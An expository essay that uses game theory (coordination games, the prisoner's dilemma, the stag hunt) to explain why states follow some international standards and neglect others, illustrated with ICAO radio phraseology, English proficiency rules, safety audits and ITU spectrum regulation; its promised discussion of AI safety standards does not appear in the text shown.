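# Why states follow coordination standards but often neglect costly safety standards, and which kind an AI safety standard would be

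## Two kinds of international rule and the incentives behind them

States agree on common rules in many technical fields, including aviation, radio, public health and shipping, but they follow some of these rules far more reliably than others. Pilots and air traffic controllers from different countries use the same standard phrases over the radio, and an airline whose crews made up their own would endanger its own aircraft. By contrast, a ship's flag state, where the ship is registered, is responsible for its safety and has to pay for inspecting it, while much of the benefit goes to foreign crews, foreign coasts and other ships.

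The radio phrases are a coordination standard, a rule that each party wants to follow as long as the others do, because it is useful only when everyone does the same thing. The duty to inspect is a costly safety standard, a rule whose cost falls on the party that complies while much of the benefit goes to others. Compliance means doing what a rule requires. A state can fail to comply even after it ratifies a treaty and copies the text into national law, and it can comply without ever signing. An international standard for AI safety could be of either kind, or partly both, and what governments would need to do depends on which it is.

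Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a precise way to describe the difference between the two kinds of rule. In the simplest games, two states each choose between two options, and every outcome has a number for each state showing how good it is for that state.

### The coordination game

Suppose two states must each choose phrasebook A or B for their pilots and controllers. In each cell of the table, the first number is State 1's payoff and the second is State 2's.

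| | State 2 uses A | State 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 uses A** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **State 1 uses B** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both states use A and either switches to B alone, its payoff falls from 3 to 0. This is a coordination game, in which no party gains by departing alone from the common choice. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium, and this game has two, since B would serve as well as A. The states therefore need a meeting, a manual or an old habit to settle which one to use. After that they hardly need inspectors, because a phrase is useful only if the person at the other end knows it, so a state gains nothing by secretly using the wrong one.

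The loss from leaving also grows with the number of users. Abbott and Snidal, in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, sort international standards partly by this feature. Some standards involve "network externalities", where each new user makes the standard more useful to the rest. These standards have the structure of a coordination game. Others address harms or benefits to outsiders, such as the harm from pollution, and have the structure of the prisoner's dilemma.

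Coordination is harder when the parties prefer different common choices. Suppose State 1 already trains its pilots with A and State 2 with B. If both use A, State 1 gets 4 and State 2 gets 3. If both use B, the payoffs are reversed. A mismatch is still bad for both. Aggarwal and Dupont, in *Collaboration and coordination in the global political economy*, illustrate this with the traditional "Battle of the Sexes" story. A husband prefers football and a wife prefers the opera. They cannot phone each other, and both would rather attend either event together than spend the evening apart. Their historical example is the wartime negotiation between the United States and Britain over the postwar monetary order. Both governments were sure they needed a common system, but each tried to impose its own plan.

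Such quarrels can delay a standard for years. They do much less damage once the standard exists, because the state that lost the argument would still do worse by leaving on its own (in the example, it would get 0 instead of 3). Its best move is to threaten openly to leave unless the others switch, but carrying out the threat would hurt it too.

### The prisoner's dilemma

A costly safety standard can put states in the same position as the two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, whom a prosecutor questions separately. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but when both confess, they get longer sentences than if both had kept quiet.

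Suppose two states are subject to the same safety rule. A state that complies gives up *c*, and its compliance brings a benefit *b* to each state. Let *b* be 4 and *c* be 5. If both comply, each receives 8 and gives up 5, for a net gain of 3. If only one complies, the state that cheats gains 4, while the complier receives 4, gives up 5 and ends with −1. If neither complies, both get 0.

| | State 2 complies | State 2 does not |
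|---|---|---|
| **State 1 complies** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **State 1 does not** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If State 2 complies, State 1 gets 3 by complying and 4 by not complying. If State 2 does not comply, State 1 gets −1 by complying and 0 by not complying. State 1 therefore does better by not complying whatever State 2 does, and the same is true of State 2. Both end up with 0, though each would get 3 if both complied. A situation with these incentives is called a prisoner's dilemma.

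A state always gains *c* − *b*, here 1, by not complying, because complying costs it 5 and brings it only 4 of the 8 in benefits. The other 4 goes abroad. If complying cost only 3, half of the benefit would still go abroad, but each state would comply unasked because its own benefit would exceed the cost. If complying cost more than 8, the rule would be a waste even for the two states together. The dilemma therefore arises only when the cost is higher than the complier's own benefit and lower than the total benefit to both states.

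In *After Hegemony*, the political scientist Keohane (1984) calls situations like the one with a cost of 3 "harmony", because parties that pursue only their own interests advance each other's goals anyway. Cooperation, as Keohane uses the word, requires somebody to adjust. A related term is depth, which means how far a rule makes a party depart from what it would have done without the rule. A rule that costs 3 in this example has no depth, so perfect compliance with it would be unsurprising. Scholars dispute how much of the high compliance with real treaties comes from rules like this.

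**Repetition.** States usually face the same rule year after year, which changes the calculation. Suppose each state complies for as long as the other always has, and stops for good after the first violation. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Let the discount factor δ be what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth today, so that a very patient government has a δ close to 1 and a very impatient one a δ close to 0. Permanent compliance is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 4 once and then nothing. Compliance is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, that is, when δ is at least 0.25. In general the condition is

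δ ≥ (*c* − *b*)/*b*.

If the cost rises to 7, mutual compliance yields only 1 per round, while cheating against a state that complies still yields 4. The threshold rises to 0.75.

Both figures assume that the other state notices cheating at once and responds in the next round. If cheating goes unnoticed for *k* rounds, the cheating state gets *b* in each of those rounds before cooperation ends. Compliance holds only if δ*ᵏ* ≥ (*c* − *b*)/*b*, so the minimum δ rises to the *k*-th root of the old threshold.

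| Rounds of cheating before the other state responds | Lowest δ that sustains compliance, *c* = 5 | Lowest δ that sustains compliance, *c* = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

If a round is a year, a δ of 0.71 corresponds to discounting the future at about 41 percent a year, and most governments are probably more patient than that. A δ of 0.93 corresponds to between 7 and 8 percent, which is a lot to ask of a minister who expects to be out of office in two years. Raising the cost from 5 to 7 harms cooperation about as much as letting cheating go undetected for nearly five rounds. A low-cost rule can therefore survive impatient governments and slow inspection, while a high-cost rule needs both patience and quick detection. Past a certain cost (8, in this example), the rule fails however patient governments are and however quickly cheating is detected.

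The political scientist Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives a more general condition of the same form. Let *r* be the rate at which a state discounts the future, Δ the time that cheating goes unanswered, *a* the payoff from cheating on a complier, *z* the state's payoff when both comply, and *d* its loss when neither does. An agreement holds if, for both states,

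*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *d*)/(*a* − *z*)].

With *a* = *b*, *z* = 2*b* − *c* and *d* = 0, this is the condition in the worked example. The more a breakdown would hurt (a larger *d*), the easier the agreement is to sustain. Lopsided deals are fragile because the state with the worse share has a small *z* and more reason to cheat. If Δ were zero, no state could profit from cheating even briefly, so there would be no enforcement problem.

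**More than two states.** A grim trigger looks less convincing with more than two states. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) analyses a game among *N* states that reduces to the example above when *N* is two. Suppose one of three states stops complying, with *b* = 4 and *c* = 5 as before. The other two can punish it by stopping as well, which leaves everyone with 0. If they keep complying, each receives 8 and gives up 5, a net gain of 3. They would therefore rather tolerate the offender than punish it, and the offender can work this out in advance.

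Punishment is credible in this version of the game only if *c* is at least (*N* − 1)*b*. With 200 states and *b* = 4, full compliance would bring each state a benefit of 800 but would have to cost it at least 796, leaving a gain of at most 4. Barrett therefore concludes that a self-enforcing agreement can hold nearly all the world's states to full cooperation only when they have little to gain from it. The model assumes that all states are alike and barely covers partial cooperation, so it does not rule out a useful treaty among some of them.

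Barrett also separates two ways of defecting that the basic game treats as one: a state may break a treaty it has joined, or it may never join. International law has a norm against breaking a treaty but none against staying out. In the model, staying out is the harder problem, because a threat strong enough to keep states from leaving a treaty is also strong enough to keep them from breaking it. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, contains such a threat in the form of sanctions that restrict trade between parties and non-parties, while the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no equivalent.

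Trade sanctions are a form of enforcement, which means any loss that others impose on a party for not complying. In the two-state example, a loss of more than 1 for each round of non-compliance would make complying the better choice, whatever the other state did. With *c* = 7, the loss would have to exceed 3. Such a penalty also avoids part of the difficulty with three states, provided the states imposing it lose little by doing so and keep complying themselves.

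### The stag hunt

Some rules fail because the parties distrust each other, even though no one is tempted to cheat. In the stag hunt, two hunters wait for a stag that they can catch only together. Either can give up and shoot a hare instead, a smaller but certain meal. Aggarwal and Dupont rank the outcomes for each hunter from 4 (best) to 1 (worst): sharing the stag (4), taking a hare while the other waits (3), both taking hares (2), and waiting alone (1).

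In a stag hunt, then, each party prefers to comply if it trusts the other to comply, and not otherwise. If we treat the ranks as payoffs, a hunter should wait for the stag when the other is at least 50% likely to wait. Rules of this type are common where every contribution is necessary. Aggarwal and Dupont's example is financial stability among the major financial centres, since trouble in any one can spread to all.

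Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something very like a stag hunt. In the earlier example, *b* = 4 and *c* = 5. If the discount factor is 0.5 and each state chooses once between the grim trigger and never complying, two states that both use the trigger get 6 each over the long run. If only one uses the trigger, it gets −1 and the other gets 4. If neither ever complies, both get 0. Each state therefore does best to use the trigger if its partner does, and never to comply if its partner never will. States this patient no longer gain by exploiting a partner that starts out complying, but each still needs to believe that the other will comply.

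### Coordination and collaboration

In the early 1980s, international relations scholars worked out what these games imply for treaties. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, considers when self-interested states with no government above them would give up deciding alone. They might do so in a "dilemma of common aversions", where the parties want to avoid some outcome, such as a collision, and need to settle on one of several ways to avoid it. States deal with this by coordination, for which a convention can be enough. They might also do so in a "dilemma of common interests", of which the prisoner's dilemma is the standard case. This calls for collaboration, which is more formal and needs ways to watch for cheating and secure compliance. According to Fearon's summary, Stein put product standards and the conventions on radio and air traffic under coordination, and put the American-Soviet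 agreements limiting strategic arms, the International Coffee Agreement and the overuse of shared resources under collaboration.

In Stein's account, coordination enforces itself in a strict sense, meaning that a party that departs from it suffers immediately and as a direct result of its own departure. The economist L. G. Telser had used the term more loosely, for any arrangement in which others' later responses make cheating a net loss. The repeated prisoner's dilemma meets Telser's definition whenever δ is high enough but never meets Stein's, because the cheat is better off in the first round (4 against 3) and suffers later only if someone notices and reacts. The strict sense is more useful for classifying rules because it separates those that need monitoring from those that don't.

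Stein also doubted that repeated play does much to help states cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The argument assumes that play has no foreseeable end, but states can disappear, and the stakes are often so high that fear of being exploited outweighs any hope of future gains. This objection is serious for arms control but weaker for rules on, say, ship inspection, where no state risks its survival by complying for a year while another cheats. Stein did think treaties could help in situations that resemble the stag hunt. Some states will extradite fugitives only if they can be sure of the same treatment in return, and an extradition treaty gives them that assurance.

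Three years later, Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, objected to treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. Snidal compared it with the coordination game along four dimensions: how many options the parties have, how often they play, how many of them there are, and how power is distributed among them. Snidal found that the two games differ in how institutionalised, stable and adaptable international arrangements become, and in the role of a dominant state. Snidal offered the coordination game as a complement to the prisoner's dilemma, not a replacement for it.

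Besides their payoffs, the two games differ in how repetition, the number of parties and a state's size affect cooperation. Repetition makes compliance possible in the prisoner's dilemma. In a coordination game it mainly raises the stakes of the first choice, since the parties will live with it for a long time. Fearon notes that Snidal saw this possibility but expected the stability of coordination to outweigh it. Additional parties weaken the threat of punishment in the prisoner's dilemma, but in a coordination game they give each member more to lose by leaving. A state with enough traffic can settle a coordination problem just by choosing, because others lose if they fail to match it. In a prisoner's dilemma, its size helps only if it is willing to cover the others' share or make them contribute.

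### Rules that mix the two

Fearon argues that choosing between a coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma is misleading. There are nearly always many ways to write a treaty, and states disagree about which is best, so they must first bargain over the terms (a coordination game in which they prefer different outcomes) and then enforce them (usually a prisoner's dilemma). Air traffic guidelines are among Fearon's very few examples of agreements that may be largely self-enforcing.

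The two stages also interfere with each other. In Fearon's model, each state can hold out for the version it prefers, but it goes without any agreement in the meantime. Patience makes compliance easier to sustain, but it also makes holding out more attractive. Better terms worth 1 unit a year are worth 10 in total to a government that discounts at 10 percent a year and 50 to one that discounts at 2 percent. So patient states may take longer to agree on a rule that they would then keep. If states expect that no version could be enforced, they have no reason to bargain seriously, so existing treaties probably come disproportionately from areas where enforcement looked manageable.

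This criticism is stronger against classifying whole fields, such as shipping or arms control, than against classifying individual requirements. A single treaty on ship safety can set a common format for certificates, which port officials everywhere want to be able to read, and also require the inspections that the certificates are supposed to be based on. A flag state may follow the format exactly but skimp on the inspections.

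Incentives can also change after a rule is in place. Frischmann (2003), in *A Dynamic Institutional Theory of International Law*, points out that standard game theory models predict institutions to monitor, reward and punish states, but that real treaties also include procedures for adjusting commitments. These let states respond when new science, new technology or other events change the costs and benefits, without renegotiating the whole agreement each time.

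As Fearon complains, the theory doesn't specify how a particular state ranks the outcomes, and it is easy to reason in a circle by concluding that a rule must have been a coordination game because states follow it. A test of whether cost explains compliance must therefore estimate the rule's cost, and who received the benefit, without looking at whether states obeyed it. It must also check for capacity, meaning the money, staff and skill a state needs in order to comply if it wants to, which the games assume states have. A government with no trained inspectors will fail to inspect its ships whatever the payoffs are, and penalizing it will not provide the training.

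## Aviation: standard radio phrases and the English test for pilots and controllers

Two international rules cover how pilots and air traffic controllers talk on the radio. One sets standard phrases for routine messages, and the other requires them to know the language well enough to cope when no standard phrase fits. Both come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, which has 193 member states. The rules fall under the same treaty and apply to the same people, but the language requirement can take far more work to meet. Trainees learn the phrases along with the rest of the job. Reaching the required level of English can take a non-native speaker years, and anyone below the top level has to retake the test at intervals.

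### How ICAO's rules bind

The ICAO Council, a body of 36 member states, adopts standards as annexes to ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944. A standard applies to every member by default. Under Article 38, a state that finds it impracticable to comply fully, or that wants a different rule, must immediately notify ICAO of the difference, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. A state that gives this notice can therefore openly depart from a standard without breaching the treaty.

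Many states also fail to give proper notice of where their practices differ from ICAO's standards. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, found that over 60% of audited states had an effective system for identifying differences and notifying ICAO of them. But 80% had trouble identifying the significant ones and publishing them in the national handbook that pilots consult. So the fact that a state hasn't reported a difference is poor evidence that it complies with the standard.

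The phrases have a weaker legal status than the language requirement. An annex requires pilots and controllers to use standard phraseology wherever it exists, but most of the phrases are in ICAO's Procedures for Air Navigation Services, which rank below standards. States have no Article 38 duty to report departures from these procedures, as ICAO explains, although they must still publish significant ones. If legal force determined compliance, states would follow the language requirement more closely than the phrases.

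### Why both sides want the expected phrase

In *Air Safety, Language Assessment Policy, and Policy Implementation*, the linguist Alderson (2009) describes standard phraseology as a restricted code for highly predictable situations. A pilot entering a new controller's airspace gives a greeting, a call sign, an altitude and a route, in that order. The controller already has the flight plan and is expecting the call, so mostly has to check the message against what it should contain. This works even when the sound is bad, as it often is. Analysis of incidents has helped remove ambiguous wording. In the worst accident Alderson lists, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, killing 583 people, after a misunderstanding of the words "at takeoff".

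Improvising a phrase can lead a pilot to fly at the wrong altitude, at the risk of their own life, or force a controller to repeat an instruction, or even put two aircraft on a collision course. Either one is worse off within seconds of using a phrase the other does not expect, so the rule comes close to enforcing itself in Stein's strict sense.

Most of the evidence on how pilots and controllers actually use the standard phrases concerns failures. Alderson quotes another researcher's judgement that misunderstandings in routine exchanges are infrequent and easily resolved. But Alderson also describes an exchange at New York's JFK airport in which an Air China pilot and the controller could not understand each other, and the controller, a native English speaker, did not use the standard phrases. IATA, the airlines' trade association, surveyed pilots and controllers about the problem. Its *Pilots/Air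 Traffic Controllers Phraseology Study* (2011) collected cases where non-standard or local phrases had caused misunderstandings or could do so. According to ICAO (2026), a task force of experts that met in Paris in May 2026 still listed inconsistent use of standard phraseology as a significant safety concern.

Native speakers may be a large part of the problem. Abdullayeva's *ICAO EUR/NAT EASPG LPRI TF* presents a search of an incident database from 2020 to early 2023 that returned 1,942 reports of communication trouble. In the larger of its two categories, which includes misinterpretation and non-standard terms, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada had the most reports. These are raw counts, which tend to be higher in countries with heavy traffic and good reporting habits. Still, the pattern is plausible. When a controller slips into everyday English, pilots who share that English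 usually understand, so the habit can persist where most pilots on the frequency do.

### The American exception: "position and hold"

Careless controllers depart from the standard phrases out of habit, but the United States did so for years as national policy. When a controller wants an aircraft to enter the runway but not yet take off, the ICAO phrase is "line up and wait". American controllers said "position and hold". In July 2000 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, recommended that the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), require ICAO phraseology for airport surface operations. American controllers switched to "line up and wait" on 30 September 2010.

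The old phrase, "position and hold," sent an aircraft onto an active runway, but it was easy to confuse with "hold position," which told a pilot to stay put. *ATC will soon ask you to 'Line up and wait'* (2010), a customer notice from the flight-planning company iFlightPlanner, mentioned this kind of confusion as one thing the new wording should reduce. The safety board had issued six recommendations in July 2000, and the FAA was about to adopt a single change. "We needed to wait nine years for that?" the board's chairman, Deborah Hersman, asked at a runway safety summit, as AVweb reported.

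Part of the explanation is the cost of switching. Changing one phrase means briefing every pilot and controller in the country, and for a while some of them will still say or expect the old one. The benefit depends on how often domestic speakers talk to foreign ones. Suppose two countries face the same retraining cost relative to their traffic, and the only benefit is fewer misunderstandings with foreign crews. If half the crews in the first country are foreign and the benefit takes 4 years to cover the cost, it takes 20 years in the second, where a tenth are foreign. The United States has a vast domestic market in which nearly everybody already shared a phrase, so it had less to gain from switching. Foreign crews who flew there had to learn the American wording as well as ICAO's.

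This case qualifies the simple coordination game, in which a state that departs alone from the common choice gets nothing. A pilot needs to share a phrase only with others on the same frequency, so a country with enough internal traffic loses little by keeping its own convention. Much of the ten-year delay probably came from the decision itself, since retraining does not account for all of it. An expert panel assessed the risks of switching in a document dated May 2009. The FAA's *Phraseology change in Air Traffic “Taxi Into Position And Hold” (TIPH) Instruction* (2010), a bulletin asking operators to brief their staff, is dated 10 August 2010, seven weeks before the change, so the switch was quick once the agency had decided. No other state forced the decision, and the pressure on record came from American safety bodies.

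### The language requirement

Standard phrases do not cover unexpected events such as a fuel shortage or a sick passenger. In 1996 two airliners collided over India, killing 349 people. Poor English was a key contributing factor. *ICAO language proficiency requirements* (Barrette-Sabourin, 2008) traces the English test requirement to that accident. The ICAO Assembly, where every member has a vote, called for action in 1998. The Council adopted the requirement in March 2003 and gave states until 5 March 2008 to comply.

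By then, pilots and controllers on international operations had to show at least Level 4 on a six-level scale. A Level 4 speaker may have a strong accent and make mistakes, but understands most of what is said about common, work-related topics and can clear up misunderstandings by checking. The rule covers any language used on the radio, but English must be available on request at every ground station serving designated international airports and routes. Alderson notes that ICAO recommends retesting Level 4 speakers every three years.

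So the cost recurs, and it falls almost entirely on countries where English is not the main language. A federation of aircraft owners and pilots, quoted by AIN (2007), warned that few states were ready to certify the "hundreds of thousands" of people affected. *Speak Up* (Werfelman, 2011) collects what governments told the Assembly in 2010. Russia had 150 instructors at 30 training centres and had tested 88% of the nearly 5,500 controllers cleared to work in English. Only 41% of those tested, about 2,000 people, reached Level 4. Nepal had found three trainers for basic aviation English. China reported that most of its international pilots had passed but some older ones had little English to build on. It proposed moving the deadline to March 2014.

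It is harder to say who benefits. A crew that cannot explain its emergency is the first to suffer, so a government that pays for English lessons protects its own pilots and passengers. But it also protects every other aircraft in the same airspace, including those of countries that paid nothing, and the benefit appears only in the rare cases when the standard phrases are not enough. The English requirement is best described as a costly safety standard that also substantially benefits the country paying for it.

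States were slow to meet the English requirement. By May 2008, two months after the deadline, 44 of 190 had told ICAO that they complied, according to Barrette-Sabourin. By July 2010 the number was 54, and Werfelman reports that 106 states said they would comply by March 2011. In January 2013, only 81 said they did, according to ICAO's *Implementation Status of English Language Proficiency Requirements* (2013). States reported their own status, so these figures probably overstate compliance.

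Cost explains only part of this pattern. According to AeroSafety World (2007), the states that answered ICAO's surveys before the deadline were largely English-speaking, and most said they were ready. Yet Cuba reported that about 99% of its 309 pilots and 247 controllers had reached Level 4, though it told the Assembly that this had taken a significant investment of time and money. Cuba is not rich, but it had only 556 people to teach. A government with thousands of controllers and too few teachers could be just as willing to comply and still need years to do it.

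### A penalty that states agreed to waive

Under Article 39 of the Chicago Convention, a state must write on a person's licence every way they fall short of the ICAO standard. Article 40 bars anyone with such an endorsement from flying internationally without permission from the states whose territory they enter. A pilot below Level 4 could therefore fly abroad only if each country on the route agreed. In effect, the treaty makes every state a gatekeeper, a party that controls something others need and can withhold it from those who do not comply.

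In September 2007, six months before the deadline, the Assembly urged members not to use this power. It asked them to waive the permission requirement until March 2011 for pilots who did not meet the standard, as long as the state that issued the licence had published a compliance plan and notified ICAO of the difference. It also asked them to let their own airlines keep flying to countries whose controllers did not meet the standard. In 2010 the Assembly kept the 2011 date but asked for a "flexible approach" to states that were making progress, and said nobody should use the rule to gain a commercial advantage. In 2013, ten years after adopting the standard, the Council proposed dropping these clauses.

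The waiver is easy to understand because only 44 of 190 states were ready, and strict use of Article 40 could have grounded crews from most of the world. The compliant states would also have lost flights, passengers and airport revenue. Like the two compliant states in the earlier three-state example, they would rather tolerate offenders than punish them, though here the offenders were the majority.

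In exchange for the waiver, states had to do little more than publish a plan. In May 2008, at least 60 states had neither declared compliance nor filed a plan, and in January 2013 there were still 23. ICAO checked that the plans were complete but lacked the resources to verify their contents. The number of states reporting compliance nearly doubled in those years, so the softer approach did not stop progress. We cannot tell from these figures whether a credible threat would have sped it up, because no state faced one.

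ICAO later withdrew its public map of states' plans, as its *Language Proficiency Requirements (LPR)* announced, and used its audits as the measure instead. In 2013 states satisfied 67.75% of the audit questions on language. An undated ICAO page gives a figure above 70%, with some states at or near 100%. The questions cover whether a state has a system for testing pilots and controllers and whether its quality conforms to ICAO's rules, but not how well they speak.

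The distinction matters because the tests are often weak. Alderson sent a detailed questionnaire to 74 organisations and individuals believed to provide tests for licensing. Only 22 sent relevant replies, and only a minority of these showed adequate concern for quality control. Failing to reply does not prove that a test is bad, as Alderson concedes, but it is a poor sign when the result decides who may fly. Fifteen years later, testing had not improved much. Popa (2024), in *ICAO Language Proficiency Requirements*, told a workshop in Lima that national regulations included the requirement, licences carried the endorsements and audit results were good, and then asked whether the overall objective had been met. The problems Popa listed included an unregulated testing industry, a shortage of expertise and "test-shopping", in which candidates look for the test that suits them best. Popa also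 observed that mutual recognition had become a problem instead of a solution. If a state must accept certificates from abroad, a strict examiner at home mainly sends candidates elsewhere.

A government can therefore satisfy much of the rule on paper for less than it costs to teach people English. It can't do this with standard phrases, because the person at the other end of the radio hears whether they are used correctly every time.

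### What the audit scores show

ICAO's auditors work through a list of questions (790 in the edition used from 2022 to 2024) about a state's laws, staff and inspections. The state's score, called effective implementation, is the share of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. The average for 159 states was 68.67% at the end of 2024, up from 62.47% in 2014. It reached 69% in 2025, according to ICAO. Accident investigation had the lowest score of the eight areas, at 56.05%.

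| Audit area | Average in 2014 (%) | Average in 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness of aircraft | 74.5 | 82.5 |
| Legislation | 67.3 | 78.8 |
| Personnel licensing and training | 69.6 | 74.5 |
| Civil aviation organisation | 62.2 | 73.8 |
| Aircraft operations | 64.9 | 71.9 |
| Air navigation services | 56.9 | 66.4 |
| Aerodromes | 60.1 | 66.4 |
| Accident investigation | 53.5 | 56.1 |

Accident investigation fits the theory well. The state where an aircraft crashes pays for the investigation and risks embarrassing its own airline or regulator, while airlines everywhere can use the lessons. Only 28% of states had procedures for sending investigation data to ICAO in the required format, and fewer than half had effective procedures for completing and publishing final reports within a year. Search and rescue, which is part of air navigation services, also serves both foreigners and citizens.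 The average for search and rescue was below 50%, and only a third of states ensured that their rescue organisation coordinated with its neighbours.

Aerodromes fit this pattern less well. A safe runway is expensive but benefits the country's own airlines and passengers every day, yet aerodromes score no better than air navigation. ICAO offers a different explanation for the three lowest scores, which are for accident investigation, air navigation and aerodromes. Its audits have covered airworthiness, operations and licensing since 1999 but added these three areas only in 2005, so states may have had less time to respond. Money and staff matter too, since 45% of states did not ensure that their authorities could attract and keep enough qualified people. The ranking by area is therefore weak evidence that cost and foreign benefit determine compliance.

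Comparing tasks is more informative, because each task spans all the areas. States averaged 78.3% on passing the basic aviation law, 63.1% on continuing surveillance and 57.1% on resolving the safety problems they found. A government can copy a model law once, but it has to pay inspectors every year, and fixing a problem may mean grounding a national airline. Oversight can also get worse over time. Among states audited more than once in the ten years to 2024, ICAO counted 50 cases in which the score rose and 39 in which it fell. In 2025 its auditors identified 2,862 new deficiencies and closed 985, according to ICAO's *Insight* (2026).

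### Putting a price on weak oversight

A state with a large market can keep foreign aircraft out of its airspace, which an audit score alone cannot do. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, a state must recognise foreign licences and certificates only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. The United States and the European Union have used that condition as a basis for restricting foreign airlines' access.

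Since 1992 the FAA has rated foreign aviation authorities against ICAO standards. If a country falls to Category 2, its airlines can usually keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer inspection, but cannot add new ones or carry passengers under an American partner's flight numbers. The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006, and it can ban all the airlines a state has certified if it loses confidence in that state's oversight. In 2007 it banned every Indonesian airline. It readmitted the national carrier, Garuda, and a few others in 2009, and the last Indonesian airlines in 2018.

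Both measures work like the penalty in the two-state example, except that the loss falls first on the penalized state's airlines, which then have a reason to press their government to pay for inspection. Those who impose the penalty lose little. American and European airlines may even gain from weaker competition, so the power to impose it also invites suspicion of protectionism.

Two downgrades by the FAA suggest that the size of the penalty matters. Mexico, whose airlines depend heavily on routes to the United States, lost its top rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023, after changing its aviation law. Thailand lost its rating in December 2015, when no Thai airline was flying to the United States, and did not regain it until April 2025. Two cases cannot settle the question, and the countries also differed in other ways. Thailand, for example, was under pressure from ICAO,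 which raised a formal safety concern about its licensing of airlines in June 2015. ICAO lifted that concern in October 2017, more than seven years before the FAA restored the rating.

The ratings and the airline list also avoid the problem that kept Article 40 from working in 2008. The United States or the EU can single out one country while traffic with the rest continues. No one could have done that with the English test, because most of the world had not yet passed it.

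## Radio spectrum: why states avoid interference and when they cause it

Standard phrases help a pilot only if the radio channel is clear, and a transmitter in another country can block it. All countries use the same radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that can carry signals, and signals cross borders. The Radio Regulations, a treaty that dates from 1906, set out how states share the spectrum. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, administers the treaty but cannot punish a state that breaks it. States follow most of the treaty anyway. The most serious exceptions occur when a government wants to cause interference, either to silence a broadcast or to throw an enemy's drones off course.

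### How two transmitters ruin each other's signal

Suppose a radio station broadcasts at 100 MHz and a station across the border starts up on the same frequency. A receiver within range of both often can't separate the two signals, so each station loses listeners in the area they both reach. If one station raises its power, the other can do the same, and then both pay for more electricity and still interfere.

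If one station moves to 101 MHz, both come through clearly and neither has a reason to move onto the other's frequency. This is a coordination game in which the two states need different frequencies instead of the same one. If one frequency is better, the payoffs can match those of the two states that trained their pilots with different phrasebooks: 4 for the state with the better frequency, 3 for the other, and 0 for both if they choose the same one.

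States also gain from using the same band for the same purpose. An airliner can cross a continent with one set of radios because every country on the way reserves the same bands for aviation.

The Radio Regulations treat interference as harmful if it endangers navigation or another safety service, or if it seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts any other service that follows the rules. Article 45 of ITU's constitution requires states to operate all stations without causing such interference to other members. The Regulations also forbid "false or misleading signals" (quoted in ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service*). A government that learns of harmful interference on frequencies used for distress calls or flight safety must act immediately.

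### What ITU can and cannot do

The Regulations divide the spectrum into bands and allocate each one to services such as broadcasting, mobile phones or satellite navigation. Governments then license stations within those bands. If a station could affect other countries, its government sends the details to ITU, which publishes them. Governments that expect interference can object, and the two sides negotiate over the station's power, direction or frequency. ITU then records the frequency assignment in an international register. Later stations must not interfere with the recorded station and cannot demand protection from it. The legal writer Copiz calls this method "first-in-time, first-in-right" when it is applied to satellites. World radio conferences revise the Regulations every three or four years, and the next is in Shanghai in October 2027, according to Slovenia's communications regulator,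 AKOS (2026).

Disputes that governments cannot settle themselves go to the 12-member Radio Regulations Board, which can ask, urge and publish. A complaint from Iran shows the limits of its authority. Since 2023 the Board has been considering Iran's objection to Starlink, the American satellite internet service, whose terminals people in Iran use without the government's permission. ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026) records that the operator can switch the terminals off, and that the Board urged the United States and Norway to make sure it did. Neither government had replied. Iran asked the Board to start suspending Starlink's frequency assignments, and the Board answered, for the second time that year, that it had no authority to do so.

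Most stations never come before the Board. The register holds millions of assignments, and the agenda for the Board's meeting that ended on 3 July 2026 covered four disputes over harmful interference. This comparison makes the system look somewhat better than it is, because the Board sees only the disputes that governments fail to settle or decide to escalate. Still, a complaint is sometimes enough to stop interference, as in two recent cases where nobody threatened a penalty. France asked the Board to consider interference with one of its satellites in March 2026, and ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026) note that the interference had stopped before the Board discussed it. Britain, which had complained of interference with the BBC's shortwave broadcasts on 15,295 kHz, began checking the frequency daily on 26 March and had heard no interference by the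 July meeting.

### Who gets the better frequency

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Krasner argued that the main conflict in communications is over which common rule to adopt, and that cheating is a lesser problem. A prisoner's dilemma leaves states below the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no party can do better without another doing worse. In communications, Krasner found, states mostly fight over which point on the frontier to choose, and the more powerful states get the points they prefer.

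Krasner used the same idea to explain why some fields have international rules and others don't. No state can decide alone how the spectrum is used, because others can always interfere with its signals, so even powerful states need an agreement. The rules changed as power shifted between states. In broadcasting to foreign audiences and observing other countries from space, some states had much more power than others, governments disagreed on basic principles, and they did not agree on common rules.

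One example is the dispute over satellite positions. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays over the same spot and a fixed dish can receive its signal. Satellites that use the same frequencies must be kept apart, which limits the number of useful positions. In the 1970s only a few countries could afford to launch satellites, and ITU's usual rule would have let them claim positions first. Developing countries wanted ITU to reserve positions for every country, including those that could not yet use them.

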